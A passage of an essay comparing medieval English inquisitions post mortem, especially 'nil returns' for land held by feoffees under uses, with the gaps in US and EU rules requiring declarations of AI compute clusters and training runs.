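# Medieval inquests that recorded landowners as holding no land, and what they show about declared holdings of AI compute

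## What the inquests asked, and what compute reporting rules ask

When a landholder died in late medieval England and royal officials believed that he or she had held land directly of the king, they ordered a local inquiry. A jury swore to what land the dead person had held in that county, what it was worth and who the heir was. Historians call both the inquiry and the resulting document an inquisition post mortem. According to the *Introduction* (2013) to a scholarly companion on the subject, many thousands of these documents exist, the earliest from 1235–6, and the practice lasted until 1660. The Crown wanted them because it could collect money when such a landholder died.

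These records list some very rich people as holding no land. In May 1375 a jury met at Yeovil, in Somerset, to report on the lands of an earl, evidently John Hastings, earl of Pembroke. According to the summary in British History Online's *Inquisitions Post Mortem, Edward III, Files 246-248*, the jurors found that he "held no lands" in the county. They then named the manors of Berwick and Stoford, Odcombe, Milverton and Little Marston, all held of the king by knight's service, and explained that the earl had conveyed them to a group of other people six years before. Nine days later a second jury, sitting at Milverton, found that the earl had died in possession of Milverton, and seems to have been unsure about the rest. The juries also disagreed about the day he died. The first gave 16 April and the second 24 April, two days after the date on the order for the inquiry.

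Historians have many examples of nil returns, in which an inquest found that the dead person held no land in that county. A similar puzzle can arise with compute, the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models, chiefly specialised chips in data centres. One company may own a cluster of chips while another decides how to use it. So if a government tells everyone to declare the large clusters they hold, an AI developer could truthfully answer that it holds none while controlling a cluster that another company owns.

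Two differences limit the comparison. Sworn jurors gave the verdict on the earl, whereas compute rules have mostly relied on companies to describe themselves. The Crown wanted revenue, while the officials who wrote the compute rules worried about what powerful AI models might do and whether their own country's defence industry could rely on them. The comparison does not appear in the well-known writing on compute governance, though it may have been published elsewhere.

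### Land held of the king

English law started from the theory that only the king owned land outright. Everyone else held land "of" somebody in return for service. *Inquisitiones Post Mortem*, a Victorian introduction to the Kent records, quotes an illustration from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone. The king grants a manor to A, and A grants part of it to B. B now holds of A, and A holds of the king, which makes A a tenant-in-chief.

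The classic service was military. A tenant with one knight's fee, a unit of land worth about £20 a year around 1300, owed the king forty days of war service a year. The fighting had lapsed long before 1400, but the payments and rights that went with it, called feudal incidents, continued. The inquests were held because of these incidents.

Blackstone counted seven incidents, and most of the valuable ones fell due at a death. Before taking over the land, an adult heir paid a relief, eventually fixed at 100 shillings for each knight's fee, and also owed primer seisin, a year's profits. If there was no heir, the land went back to the king by escheat. If the heir was under age (twenty-one for a man, fourteen for a woman), the king had wardship, which gave him custody of both the heir and the land and let him keep the profits without having to account for them. He could also choose whom the ward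 married, and a ward who refused the match owed him its market value. Kings could sell these rights to third parties, who did not have to be the child's next of kin, according to The National Archives' guide *Inquisitions post mortem*.

The historian Christine Carpenter explains in *General Introduction to the New Series* that, under prerogative wardship, if a family held anything of the king in chief, however small, the king took custody of a child heir's whole estate. The first Somerset jury reported that the earl's heir was a boy of two and a half. His wardship could last more than eighteen years, and the jurors' answer about the manors directly affected how much land came with it.

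None of this made the king very rich by the later Middle Ages. As early as 1284, an official estimate put primer seisin at only 300 marks (£200) a year, and taxes voted by parliament were becoming the way to pay for wars. But kings still wanted to know what they had, partly because wardships made good gifts for supporters.

They also had trouble knowing whom to ask about. The system dated from a time when there were perhaps a hundred tenants-in-chief. After the statute of Quia Emptores in 1290, a buyer of land stepped into the seller's place in the feudal chain, so anyone who bought land held of the king became the king's tenant. Carpenter notes that it was no longer obvious who the Crown's tenants were outside the peerage. Inquests served partly to identify them.

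### The inquest, step by step

The process began with news of a death, which may often have come from the heir. An adult heir wanted the process finished quickly, since it was the only way to get the land out of the king's hands. The chancery, the king's writing office, then sent a writ to the escheator of each county where the dead person might have held land. Historians call this writ *diem clausit extremum*, "he closed his last day". The escheator, usually a middling member of the gentry, was the county official responsible for taking land into the king's hands. He seized the land before making his inquiries.

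The writ told him to find out:

- what land the dead person had held in the county;
- of whom, whether the king or some other lord;
- by what service;
- what the land was worth in a year;
- who the next heir was, and how old.

From the 1340s juries increasingly gave the date of death as well.

The escheator had the sheriff summon a jury to answer the questions, usually twelve local men, mostly from below the gentry. Carpenter doubts that they could have answered most of the questions from their own knowledge. Detailed surveys of a manor and complicated family settlements must have come from the family's own papers, and many returns mention deeds "shown in evidence to the jurors". On this reading, the jury's main job was to vouch for documents the family had brought.

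That makes a jury's verdict more like a self-declaration, though the two still differ. Jurors could spot a forged deed because a supposed witness had died before its date, and those who lived on the manor could tell when its description was wrong. But interested parties could sometimes choose the jury. In 1480 William Gascoigne agreed with the escheator of Nottinghamshire and Derbyshire to name the jurors for the inquest on William Plumpton, for £4 plus a "reward" of twenty shillings. The jury then named Gascoigne's brother-in-law as heir. Even here, Carpenter thinks the information about the land was probably sound, because the dispute was about who should inherit it and the bargain gave the escheator access to good records.

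The valuations are less reliable. When the earl of Warwick died in 1439, the inquest figure for the manor of Patshull in Staffordshire was £10 6s. 8d. His own officials had recently valued it at £29 9s. 1½d.

Once the jury had sworn, the escheator returned the writ and the verdict to the chancery. A statute of 1360–1 called for a document in two matching parts. The jurors kept one part under the escheator's seal, and the escheator kept the other under theirs. In the same year parliament enacted that escheators should hold inquests "openly, and not privily". The exchequer, the king's financial office, had its own copy, which it used to price wardships and check the escheator's accounts.

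All this could take less than a month, but it could also take much longer. In 1404 the escheator John Strange held the inquest on Robert Robell almost three months after the writ probably reached him. *IPM process heir and inheritance* (2012), a case study of that inquest, treats the delay as fairly ordinary for the period. A Herefordshire escheator took more than a year to answer a writ of July 1426, and then reported that the tenant held no land there.

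The chancery clerks did read the returns. If a return left something out, such as the heir's age, they could send a further writ, *melius inquirendo*, to ask for it. If they knew from another source that the dead person had held more land than the jury had found, they could send the writ *que plura*, ordering the escheator to look for it. If more than a year had passed since the death, they used a different opening writ, *mandamus*, with an added question about who had been occupying the land and taking its profits in the meantime. That question, which the chancery asked only in these late cases, was the closest the standard forms came to covering who actually benefited from the land.

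### Seisin, title and control

The two Somerset juries disagreed about seisin, which is possession of freehold land as the common law recognised it. An inquest jury asked whether a person had died "seised in demesne as of fee", meaning that he had the land in his own hands and it would pass to his heirs.

A charter alone did not give seisin. One of the oldest inquests in the Kent collection, from January 1236, concerned rents that Robert de Rokel had given to the Prior of Modinden. The king wanted to know whether the Prior had been in seisin of them while Robert was alive, and for how long. Among other things, the jurors answered that he had been in seisin of a rent of 14s. 6d. and eight hens for two years before Robert's death. They were checking that the gift had taken effect. The Yeovil jurors of 1375 made a similar point when they added that all the earl's tenants had "attorned", that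 is, acknowledged the new holders as their lords.

But a transfer can be real in this sense and still leave the old holder in charge. Title is legal ownership, regardless of who benefits from the asset or directs its use. Control is the practical power to decide what an asset is used for and to stop others using it. One person could have title while another had control under a use, the forerunner of the trust, in which trustees called feoffees held the title to land for someone else's benefit. Feoffees had both title and seisin. An earl whose feoffees did as he told them had neither, but he still controlled the land, and nothing in the ordinary writ would have revealed this.

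An error in a record of who holds what can be a misattribution, where an asset is listed under a party who does not control it, or an omission, where the asset does not appear at all.

The first Somerset return is a misattribution if the earl was still running those manors when he died, which the verdict leaves open. It is legally correct, and it names the manors and dates the conveyance, so a suspicious clerk could start from there. The inquests on Katherine Cockerell erred by omission. When she died in 1427, the first inquiry found no land in Norfolk and only part of her land in Suffolk. A second inquiry found more but still missed some. Because some lands had no entry at all, the chancery had nothing to make it suspicious, and it learned of them only in 1431, when her granddaughter died and new juries met.

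A bare nil return is worse than either, because the document doesn't show the reason for it. In February 1429 twelve jurors at Gloucester swore that Thomas, earl of Salisbury, held no lands there of the king or of anyone else. The entry, *E-CIPM 23-269* in the online edition of the inquests, has no explanation. Perhaps he had no land in Gloucestershire and the return was simply true, or perhaps trustees held his land there or the jury did not know about it.

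### The American reporting duty of 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) was the closest equivalent yet, for compute, to the writ that ordered an inquest. In it Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require all those who "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster" to report the existence and location of each cluster and its total computing power.

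The American order's reporting clause covers much of the same ground as the medieval list. Companies had to report a cluster's location and computing power, much as juries had to give the land's county and annual value. But the clause has no counterpart to the second medieval question, *of whom* the land was held, which required a jury to name the next person up the chain. As worded, the clause did not require a company reporting a leased cluster to name the lessor, or a lessor to name the tenant. That seems a real loss, because the link between the two would show a reader where one party held title and another had control.

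Until the Secretary set something better, the duty applied to a cluster that met three conditions. The machines had to be together in a single data centre, the network joining them had to run at more than 100 gigabits per second, and their theoretical maximum speed had to be 10^20 operations per second for AI training. To turn this into chips, take the Nvidia H100, the chip most often used as a yardstick. Nvidia rates it at about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so

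10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips.

In 8-bit arithmetic the rated speed doubles, so the threshold falls to roughly 50,000 chips. The clause does not specify which arithmetic counts, so the threshold can only be put at roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, which was very high for 2023. The same order set a separate reporting threshold for models, at 10^26 operations of training. A cluster exactly at the hardware threshold, running at its full rated speed, would reach that in a million seconds, or eleven and a half days. Real training runs achieve well under the rated speed, so a month is more realistic.

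Because the condition applied to a single data centre, companies could omit holdings without lying. With performance counted at 16-bit precision, a company with 60,000 H100s at each of two sites had nothing to report.

The reporting clause's verbs are more troublesome. Suppose a special purpose vehicle, a company created to own and finance one project, buys 150,000 chips. A cloud company installs and maintains them. An AI developer rents the whole cluster for five years and decides every job that runs on it. The special purpose vehicle has acquired a cluster. The cloud company has arguably developed one and has custody of the machines. Whether the developer "possesses" anything is a legal question that no definition in the order's reporting clause answers. If only the special purpose vehicle reports, the cluster is recorded under a party with no control over its use, which is misattribution.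 If each company thinks the clause means one of the others, nobody reports the cluster, and the result is omission.

The drafters knew the difference between owning a thing and having it. In the part of section 4.2 about AI developers, they asked for "the ownership and possession of the model weights", the numbers learned in training that make up a model. For clusters, they mentioned possession but not ownership. They did not ask about control in either place. They came closer in a third provision, about cloud services, which concerned who used the machines but covered only foreign users. In it, Biden told the Secretary to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, including customers who came through a foreign reseller.

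The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, first carried out the order with a compulsory survey of AI developers in January 2024. That September it proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register (2024). The Bureau dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, which would have covered the two-site company, and raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. Every quarter, companies would notify the Bureau of any reportable activity under way or planned within six months. The Bureau would then send questions, which companies would have thirty days to answer, and could later demand corrections and clarifications, much as the chancery did with *melius inquirendo*. It expected between zero and fifteen companies to exceed the thresholds.

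The proposal would also have required a company to report if it *conducted* a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The developer in the example above would therefore have entered the record as a trainer of models, even if it possessed no chips. But a developer that used rented chips only to run finished models for customers, or to train many models each below the threshold, could still have stayed out of the record.

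The proposal had its own nil return, an "affirmation of no applicable activities". A company that had once reported, and then had nothing more to report, would send one each quarter for seven quarters, after which it could stop. A company that had never crossed a threshold would send nothing. A company's silence could therefore have meant that it had no large cluster, that its cluster was in another company's name, or that it was breaking the rule. An escheator, by contrast, had to send the chancery an answer to every writ he received, even if the answer was "nothing".

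Outsiders could not have checked the answers either, because the Bureau promised to keep everything it received confidential, as the Defense Production Act, its legal authority, requires. Twelve neighbours in an open inquest were not a very strong check on an earl, but a company's rivals, suppliers and landlords would have had no part in checking its answers.

The same legal authority shaped the stated purpose. The Bureau presented the reports largely as a survey of industrial capacity, saying that the government had to know which companies could build advanced models so that the defence industry could use them, and whether those models were safe, reliable and secure against theft. For the first aim, it may be enough to know that a cluster exists and roughly who runs it. For the safety aims, the name reported matters much more, because the government has to be able to reach whoever can start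 or stop a training run. The medieval exchequer was in an easier position because it needed only someone who would pay.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Bureau's rule was still only a proposal.

### European disclosure, and the position in 2026

The European Union's AI Act places its duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the company that puts the model on the market. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation that includes the training time and the computational resources used in training, such as the number of operations. They must give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body, on request. A provider whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train must also notify the Commission, because the Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk. Providers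 of some open models are exempt from the documentation duty.

This avoids the problem of the word "possess". A developer that rents every chip must count the rented operations as it would its own, so the compute is recorded under the party that used it. But the Act covers computing used, whereas the inquests asked about land, so it does not produce a list of clusters. A regulator learns how much computing went into a model that has reached the European market, but not necessarily where it happened or whose machines were used. The documentation leaves out computing that never led to such a model.

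Europe has something closer to a land register, though it was created under energy-efficiency law. Since 2024, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have had to report to a European database. The reports name the owner and the operator, which is more than the American order required. They do not have to name the customer who rents the machines, so a developer with exclusive use of someone else's data centre need not appear there either.

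The United States does not seem to have replaced the 2023 duty to report clusters with anything comparable. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which developers it covers, but does not make them list their clusters. The federal government came closer to asking about compute holdings through export control. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft regulation that would have required American approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world. According to PYMNTS, a trade news site summarising Bloomberg's reporting, approval would have depended partly on how much computing power the end user wanted. An end user is much closer than an owner to being the party in control. But the rule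 covered only exports, so it would not have applied to clusters already in the United States.

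## Landowners whose estates were held by trustees

An English landowner who wanted to control land without holding it could put it into a use. The earl of Pembroke may have done this with his Somerset manors, although the Yeovil jurors did not say what the new holders had promised to do with them. By the 1370s the practice was becoming widespread. Around 1500 a senior barrister, Serjeant Frowyk, estimated that half the land in England was in uses, according to the Ames Foundation's *Uses and the Statute of Uses*, a set of lecture notes on English legal history. His estimate was an impression and not the result of a survey, but he was well placed to judge.

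### How a use worked

Suppose an owner conveyed his manor to three trusted friends, and to whichever of them lived longest, and they agreed to hold it for his benefit. The conveyance was genuine. The owner had to perform livery of seisin, the ceremony that handed over possession of land, and his tenants had to acknowledge the friends as their new lords. Afterwards the friends, now feoffees, had title and seisin, and the old owner had neither.

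Most feoffees did not manage the manor, so the former owner went on using the land and taking its income. He was what is now called the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately benefits from or controls an asset held in another's name. He could also tell the feoffees, usually in a will, what to do with the manor after his death.

When the landowner died, the feoffees still held the title. He had no seisin to pass on, so his heir inherited nothing from him at common law. The feoffees were joint tenants, so when one of them died, his interest passed to the others and not to his own heirs. If few remained, they could convey the land to a new group. The historian K. B. McFarlane, in *Lancastrian kings and Lollard knights* (1972), called such a body of feoffees "an undying corporation". But if the last survivor died before anyone had replaced his colleagues, the land would descend to his heir,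 who might be a stranger to the family that had been living on it.

The Crown's most valuable claims depended on somebody inheriting. Without an inheritance, nobody owed relief or a year's profits. If the owner's son was six years old, the feoffees kept the manor for fifteen years and spent the income as the father had instructed. Without the use, the king could have had those fifteen years of profits.

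Common lawyers therefore thought the beneficiary had no closer connection with the land than "the greatest stranger in the world". They could mean this literally, as in 1464, when feoffees won the right to sue a beneficiary for cutting down trees on the land they held for him.

A beneficiary whose feoffees misbehaved therefore had to go to the chancellor, who enforced uses as a matter of conscience. By 1425 about two-thirds of the work of the chancellor's court concerned uses. The Ames Foundation's *The Development of Uses* includes a petition of about 1420 from Thomas Messynden the younger. His father had conveyed land worth £10 a year at Healing, in Lincolnshire, to two parsons and two other men, who were to convey it to the son when he turned eighteen. The son was over eighteen when he asked the chancellor for help, so presumably they had not done so.

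The chancellor's protection had gaps. His court did not settle until the second half of the fifteenth century that a dead feoffee's heir had to honour the use. A buyer who paid a dishonest feoffee for the land without knowing of the use could keep it. The beneficiary had practical control, since he decided what happened on the land from day to day, but he could lose the land through other people's bad faith in a way that an outright holder could not.

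### Why landowners accepted the risk

The use was a tax dodge, but many landowners probably cared more about being able to leave land by will, which the common law did not allow. The common law gave all the land to the eldest son, or to the daughters jointly if there were no sons. A father who wanted to provide for a younger son could give him a manor outright, but he then lost the income at once. With a use, he could keep the income for life and still decide who got the manor. Christopher St German, a legal writer of the generation after Frowyk, named wills, together with security for marriage settlements and other bargains, as the "chief and principal cause" of so much land being in use.

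Feoffees held almost all the land of Lord Dacre of the South, worth over £1,000 a year, and his will led to a famous lawsuit in the 1530s. Under his will, they were to convey some manors to his younger sons, pay his widow more than £100 a year and raise 500 marks (£333) for a niece's marriage. His heir, a grandson aged eighteen, would get land worth slightly over £700 a year at twenty-four. The king could have kept the land from the grandson for three years if it had come to him by inheritance, but his grandfather's instructions would have kept it from him for six. The use let the dead man decide where the money went, which did not necessarily favour the heir, and the king's loss was partly a side effect.

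Such instructions could govern an estate for a long time. *The law of inheritance*, a guide that accompanies the online edition of the inquests, describes the case of Richard Beauchamp, earl of Warwick, who conveyed a group of manors to feoffees in 1425. He died in 1439, and the manors were to go to his children only once the feoffees had met the conditions set in his will of 1437. These included funeral masses, religious endowments and the building of the Beauchamp chapel at Warwick.

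### Landowners who appeared to die with nothing

McFarlane wrote that the use could make a great landowner "appear to die a landless man" (p. 146). The remark comes from the introduction to the second half of his book, which deals with a group of knights suspected of heresy. One chapter is partly about the knights' landed wealth, which a historian could badly misjudge by taking the inquests at face value.

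Jurors often knew where the land had gone. About 1390 a jury at Cranborne, in Dorset, reported on John Denbaud. According to the text reproduced on the genealogy site Greybeard's Ghosts, he had no lands in the county when he died "because long before he enfeoffed" Elizabeth Brente and John Dilyngton of everything he had in Woodyates and Pentridge. The jury thus made a nil return but named the places and the people who now held them. An inquest at Crewkerne, in Somerset, had meanwhile mentioned a house and thirty acres in connection with Denbaud's family, and another man then petitioned for them. Denbaud was not a magnate, but the Yeovil jury's verdict on the earl of Pembroke, who was, followed the same pattern.

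King's College London's *E-CIPM 21-120* records that Sir John Colshull held the Cornish manor of Swannacot, worth £10 a year, jointly with his wife Anne, who outlived him. He "held no more" because he had granted a castle and other property to John Preston, the parson of St Ewe, and others by a charter of 3 April 1418, which the jurors had seen. Parsons often appear in these lists of grantees, and a country clergyman holding a knight's castle is a reasonable sign, though not proof, that somebody else was meant to benefit.

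The same form of words could describe an ordinary gift. When Thomas Holland, earl of Kent, died in 1397, a Bedford jury found that he held no lands in that county because he had given the manor of Stevington to his brother, the earl of Huntingdon, for life and with the king's licence (*Inquisitions Post Mortem, Richard II, Files 92-93*, British History Online, 1988). Huntingdon was a great nobleman and may well have kept the income, in which case the manor was under the right name. A clerk could not tell from the wording whether the brother was a real recipient or a trustee.

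All these verdicts could be legally correct. The jurors had to report on seisin, and a man whose feoffees had the seisin held nothing. If the jurors had listed the feoffees' manors as his, their answer would have been false, and the Crown could have kept land it had no right to.

### An invented estate

The effect is easier to see with a whole estate. Suppose a knight, Sir Hugh, dies in 1430, leaving a wife and a six-year-old son. His land brings in £200 a year. He holds one manor of the king and the rest of his land of other lords.

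| Land | County | Who has seisin just before he dies | Income a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two manors | Wiltshire | Feoffees | £90 |
| One manor | Wiltshire | Sir Hugh and his wife jointly | £40 |
| One manor, held of the king | Wiltshire | Sir Hugh alone | £25 |
| One manor | Wiltshire | Sir Hugh alone | £15 |
| One manor | Berkshire | Feoffees | £30 |

The Wiltshire jury must report the two manors that Sir Hugh held alone, together worth £40 a year. A careful jury would add that he held another manor jointly with his wife, who is still alive, and that he had conveyed two more to named people. The Berkshire jury would report that he held no land there, with or without an explanation.

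A man could not add his wife to his title to a manor, because he could not deliver seisin to himself. He had to convey the land away and take it back jointly with her. On 27 April 1491 Thomas Darell conveyed a manor to two men, and the next day they conveyed it to Darell, his wife Cristine and several others, including the marquess of Dorset, according to his inquest on British History Online. What the jurors later found depended on which spouse died first. When William Sambourne died in 1503, his wife Anne survived him and became "sole seised" of the land they had held together, according to the summary on British History Online. Edward Grey, Lord Lisle, outlived his wife, and the jurors found that he had died seised of land the couple had once shared, as British History Online's *Inquisitions Post Mortem, Henry VII, Entries 801-850* records. If Sir Hugh's wife had died before him, his Wiltshire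 return would have doubled from £40 to £80, although his income would have been the same.

The king gets custody of the boy and of the two manors that Sir Hugh held alone. Until the boy is twenty-one, that is worth

15 × £40 = £600.

If Sir Hugh had held everything alone, prerogative wardship would have brought in the whole estate, even though only one manor was held of the king:

15 × £200 = £3,000.

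Both figures leave out dower, the share of a husband's land that the common law gave his widow for life. The king has lost four-fifths of the income without anyone lying.

The king's claim to the £15 manor depended entirely on the £25 one. If Sir Hugh had also conveyed the £25 manor to feoffees, the king would have lost £40 a year and the custody of the boy, although the lord of the £15 manor might then have had a claim of his own. But the £25 manor was the only one that Sir Hugh needed a royal licence to convey. After 1327 the Crown confiscated land held of the king if the owner conveyed it without a licence, and returned it only on payment of a fine.

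A clerk who had only the two returns could learn of anything between £40 and the full £200 a year, depending on how much the jurors volunteered. If they named the feoffees, the £120 of land in use would be misattributed. If they stopped once they had answered the question, it would be omitted. The valuations could also be wrong. At Patshull the inquest value was only about a third of what the earl of Warwick's own officials had found. At that rate, Sir Hugh's two remaining manors would be recorded at about £14.

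### Nil returns that meant nothing was there

The chancery sometimes sent a writ to a county where the dead person had held no land. Henry, duke of Lancaster, who died in March 1361, was one of the richest men in England. The printed summary of his inquests lists, among other holdings, the castle and manor of Leicester, Kenilworth in Warwickshire, Melbourne castle in Derbyshire, and manors in Dorset, Hampshire, Wiltshire and Berkshire (the originals are at The National Archives). On 19 May a jury at Oxford found that he held no lands in Oxfordshire.

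He probably had none there. He held his great estates elsewhere in his own name, so he does not seem to have moved everything to feoffees. The Oxford jurors also seem to have known little about his family. They gave his elder daughter's age as twenty-six, while a Leicester jury a few weeks earlier had said twenty-two. Carpenter suggests that mistakes over ages and dates may have come mostly from counties that a family rarely visited. That would fit a county where the duke had no estates, but it would also fit a jury that had missed something.

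Juries in Shropshire and Staffordshire found, without giving a reason, that the earl of Kent held no lands, whereas the Bedford jury gave an explanation involving his brother. The two unexplained returns may be as innocent as the duke's. But a nil return could also be a mistake, as one on the Norfolk lawyer William Paston was in 1444, and it would be worded the same way as a correct one. Returns from other counties help a little because they show how a man usually held his land, though they cannot show whether he made an exception in one county.

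### How often the returns revealed a use

*The law of inheritance* gives the best general account available of how the inquests treated land held by feoffees. Such land may be missing from the inquests, since the former holder no longer had title, but jurors frequently described the grant. They usually described it as if it were outright, though, and rarely named the beneficiary or gave the terms.

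The 1444 inquest on John Cornwall, Lord Fanhope, was typical in recording who had title to his land but not what was to be done with it. The jurors described his grant of Ampthill and other Bedfordshire manors to feoffees, but did not mention that he had directed the feoffees to sell the estate to Ralph, Lord Cromwell. Historians know about that direction only because the parties later went to court.

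According to Carpenter, when jurors recited a deed to feoffees, they normally distinguished dead feoffees from living ones. This was correct for joint tenants, because the survivors were the current holders. A royal official who wanted to ask about a use would therefore have known whom to question.

Occasionally the jurors went further and said for whom the feoffees held the land. *Inquisitions Post Mortem, Henry VII, Entries 351-400*, by Maskelyne and Maxwell Lyte, summarises a Wiltshire inquest of 1488 on Thomas Tropnell, who had conveyed three manors, Maiden Bradley, Chicklade and Hindon, to two knights "to the use of his will". He still held other land outright, including Great Chalfield, worth £10 a year. The jurors named the feoffees and said that they were holding for Tropnell's purposes, so a clerk could not have mistaken the knights for buyers. From the 1490s jurors mentioned such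 wills much more often, because a new statute had made it matter to the Crown whether the beneficiary had left one.

Nobody seems to have published a count of nil returns, or of the share that arose because feoffees held the land. Carpenter asks how many nil returns "simply represent failure" by the escheator and jurors, but doesn't answer. Historians have used the inquests to trace the spread of the use, but mostly for the years before 1399. The later material is now easier to work with, and the online edition highlights grants to feoffees. *mapping medieval countryside* (2014), a report of a talk by the historian Matthew Holford, gives a total of about 7,000 documents covering some 15,000 holdings for 1399 to 1447.

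Anyone counting such returns would have to make some awkward decisions. The earl of Kent's Bedfordshire return says that he held nothing, then names a manor he had granted to his brother for life. The duke of Lancaster had similarly let three manors to knights for their lives, but his Hampshire jurors listed those manors among his estates. A strict count would include the earl's return and leave out the duke's, mainly because of how a clerk arranged the sentence. For nil returns that give no reason, somebody would have to search family deeds and court records to find out whether there had been any land.

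## William Paston's false return of 1444

The nil return on William Paston was wrong, and the official responsible knew it at the time. Robert Clere, escheator of Norfolk and Suffolk, held the inquest at Winterton on 2 November 1444, eleven weeks after Paston, a judge, died. Soon afterwards somebody who worked with Clere wrote to Paston's son and heir John, who was twenty-three and seems to have been in London. The letter is in Medieval Family Life's *To John Paston*, part of a digital collection of family letters.

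The writer enclosed a copy of the verdict and said it needed a better form than Clere could give it. Clere wanted John and his mother to rewrite it to help the family as much as they could. They were to seal it in Clere's name, with John's seal or any other they liked, and give it to Clere's deputy to hand in at the chancery. Clere would stand by whatever they wrote, even if he lost a large part of his goods as a result. The jury had also made findings on other matters, which he was not going to send in yet.

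Clere had already told five or six of the leading jurors in confidence that the verdict was "not effectuel in lawe", that someone might have to make a new one in London, and that the king's court might otherwise fine him. They agreed to vouch for the new version before anyone had written it. Carpenter takes the letter to mean that John should collect the seals of as many of the fifteen jurors as he cared to approach, starting with the leading men. But the writer asked only for "as many of other seales as ther be jerores". John was in London and the jurors were in Norfolk, so the writer may not have minded whose seals they were.

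Carpenter thinks Clere was asking for a favour more than doing one. She finds his helplessness odd, because he was one of the feoffees for Paston's will. Feoffees may therefore have held some of the Norfolk land, in which case the jurors were right to leave that part out. But Carpenter calls the verdict entirely erroneous, and Clere clearly thought it unacceptable.

### What the chancery received

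The return reached the chancery on 11 February 1445. According to E-CIPM, the online edition of the inquests, it had the same date and the same fifteen jurors as the copy sent to Paston's son John, but the jurors found that Paston had held no land of the king "or of any other". The copy denied only that he held land of the king in chief. That could have been true of a man whose Norfolk manors all had other lords, though it did not fully answer the writ. Either the letter-writer had shortened the verdict, or somebody later changed it from an incomplete answer to a false one.

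If John did rewrite the return, he added no manors to it. But the wording is poor evidence that he was involved, because Clere used almost the same formula for another Norfolk man, William Walton, whose nil return, also in E-CIPM, reached the chancery on the same day.

The Suffolk return is stranger. The letter-writer told John that Clere had held no inquest there, because Paston's only land in Suffolk came through his wife, but that Clere would hold one if John wished. The chancery nevertheless received a nil return from sixteen jurors at Halesworth, dated 3 November. That was a Tuesday, and the writer dated his letter to a Saturday, so he was denying an inquest supposedly held at least four days earlier. The writer may have been misinformed, but it looks as though someone made up the Suffolk return later and backdated it.

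Meanwhile a different escheator had held an inquest in Cambridgeshire. His jurors found that Paston held the manor of Snailwell of the king in chief, and listed items worth £15 17s. 4d. a year in total. They gave a different date of death, named the heir as a sixteen-year-old son called William, and described John Paston as the dead man's brother. If they had been right about the heir, prerogative wardship would have entitled the king to custody of the Norfolk land too, and a nil return in Norfolk would have saved the family five years of income from that land. No follow-up writ about the missing land or the conflicting accounts of the heir survives with these returns.

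This case led Carpenter to ask how many nil returns record a failure by the escheator and jurors. A nil return on a known landowner therefore need not mean that feoffees held the land. Without the family's papers, a jury could hardly produce even a partial list, so "nothing" was the easiest answer. One letter cannot show how often this happened, and few families left letters like the Pastons'.

### Relying on the family's papers

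William Paston had done this kind of preparation himself. In 1425 he and other lawyers toured the Norfolk and Suffolk estates that the duke of Norfolk had inherited from his mother, to prepare for the inquests on her. *CIPM XVIII.876 and the IPM process*, the case study of Robert Robell's inquest, confirms that escheators often expected heirs to supply the details, and perhaps to draft findings. Heirs also paid for the proceedings. One set of "rewards" to the jurors and officials came to more than £5, and in 1428 John Luttrell paid £4 9s. 1d. to speed up his father's inquest.

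When a family was well organised, juries in different counties could return closely matching details. Richard Beauchamp, earl of Warwick, died in 1439 with land all over England, and E-CIPM's *eCIPM 25.261-93* contains many of his inquests. Juries from Northumberland to Cornwall agreed that he had died on 30 April and that his heir's birthday was 22 March. Jurors in Northamptonshire and Oxfordshire recited the same settlement of 1425 and named the same five feoffees as having died since. The Oxfordshire jurors are unlikely to have known this from local gossip, so the earl's lawyers had presumably shown both juries the same papers.

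For this reason Carpenter is fairly confident about the inquests' lists of manors, and about which lords people held them from. But the same arrangement allowed an interested party to spread a false story. In 1428, when Lord Cromwell was disputing an inheritance with Lord Fitzhugh, juries in five counties gave a false account of the land's descent that supported Cromwell's claim, and a clerk who compared their returns would have found that they agreed.

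Families also had reason to correct mistakes that hurt them. In 1427 Thomas Roos petitioned parliament because a Buckinghamshire jury had given him a different age from the juries in every other county, and he obtained an order for a formal proof of his age. Families were unlikely to petition when a jury understated the size of an estate.

### Values that were too low

According to *‘Notoriously Unreliable’* (Holford and Hicks, 2012), by the fifteenth century the Crown wanted valuations mostly to judge what a wardship was worth as a gift to a supporter. Anyone hoping to buy a wardship, including any of the heir's relatives, would have preferred a low figure.

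The earl of Warwick's heir was fourteen, so the inquests' valuations of the estate mattered. The historians Ross and Pugh compared them with the estate officials' own figures and, Carpenter reports, found consistent under-reporting, though the extent varied a great deal. Patshull was one of the most striking cases, while at Olney, in Buckinghamshire, the inquest figure was 90 per cent of the officials'. A manor's income could easily change by a tenth from one year to the next, so the Olney figure was probably honest.

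But Olney looks worse in later inquests. The earl's widow Isabel died within a year or so of him, and their son Henry a few years later, so juries valued some of the same manors again. The table combines Ross and Pugh's comparison with figures from E-CIPM's *Olney*, *Cherhill* and *Pattingham*.

| Manor | Inquest on the earl, 1439 | Inquest on Isabel, 1440 | Inquest on Henry, 1446–7 | The earl's own valuation |
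|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olney | £40 | £20 | £26 13s. 4d. | £44 11s. |
| Patshull | £10 6s. 8d. | – | – | £29 9s. 1½d. |
| Cherhill | £30 | – | £10 | – |
| Pattingham | No value given | £13 6s. 8d. | £14 | – |

Olney's value halved in fourteen months. The 1439 figure included the right to appoint the parish priest, which may explain part of the drop, but the jurors of 1440 still called £20 the "true" value. Cherhill, in Wiltshire, lost two-thirds of its value in seven years, and only Pattingham's value stayed much the same.

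An undervalued manor, unlike a misattributed or omitted one, is still recorded under the right name. A reader could rely on these returns to check whether Warwick held Olney, but would get a badly wrong total by using them to add up the wealth of the English nobility.

### The chancery's checks and the Cockerell lands

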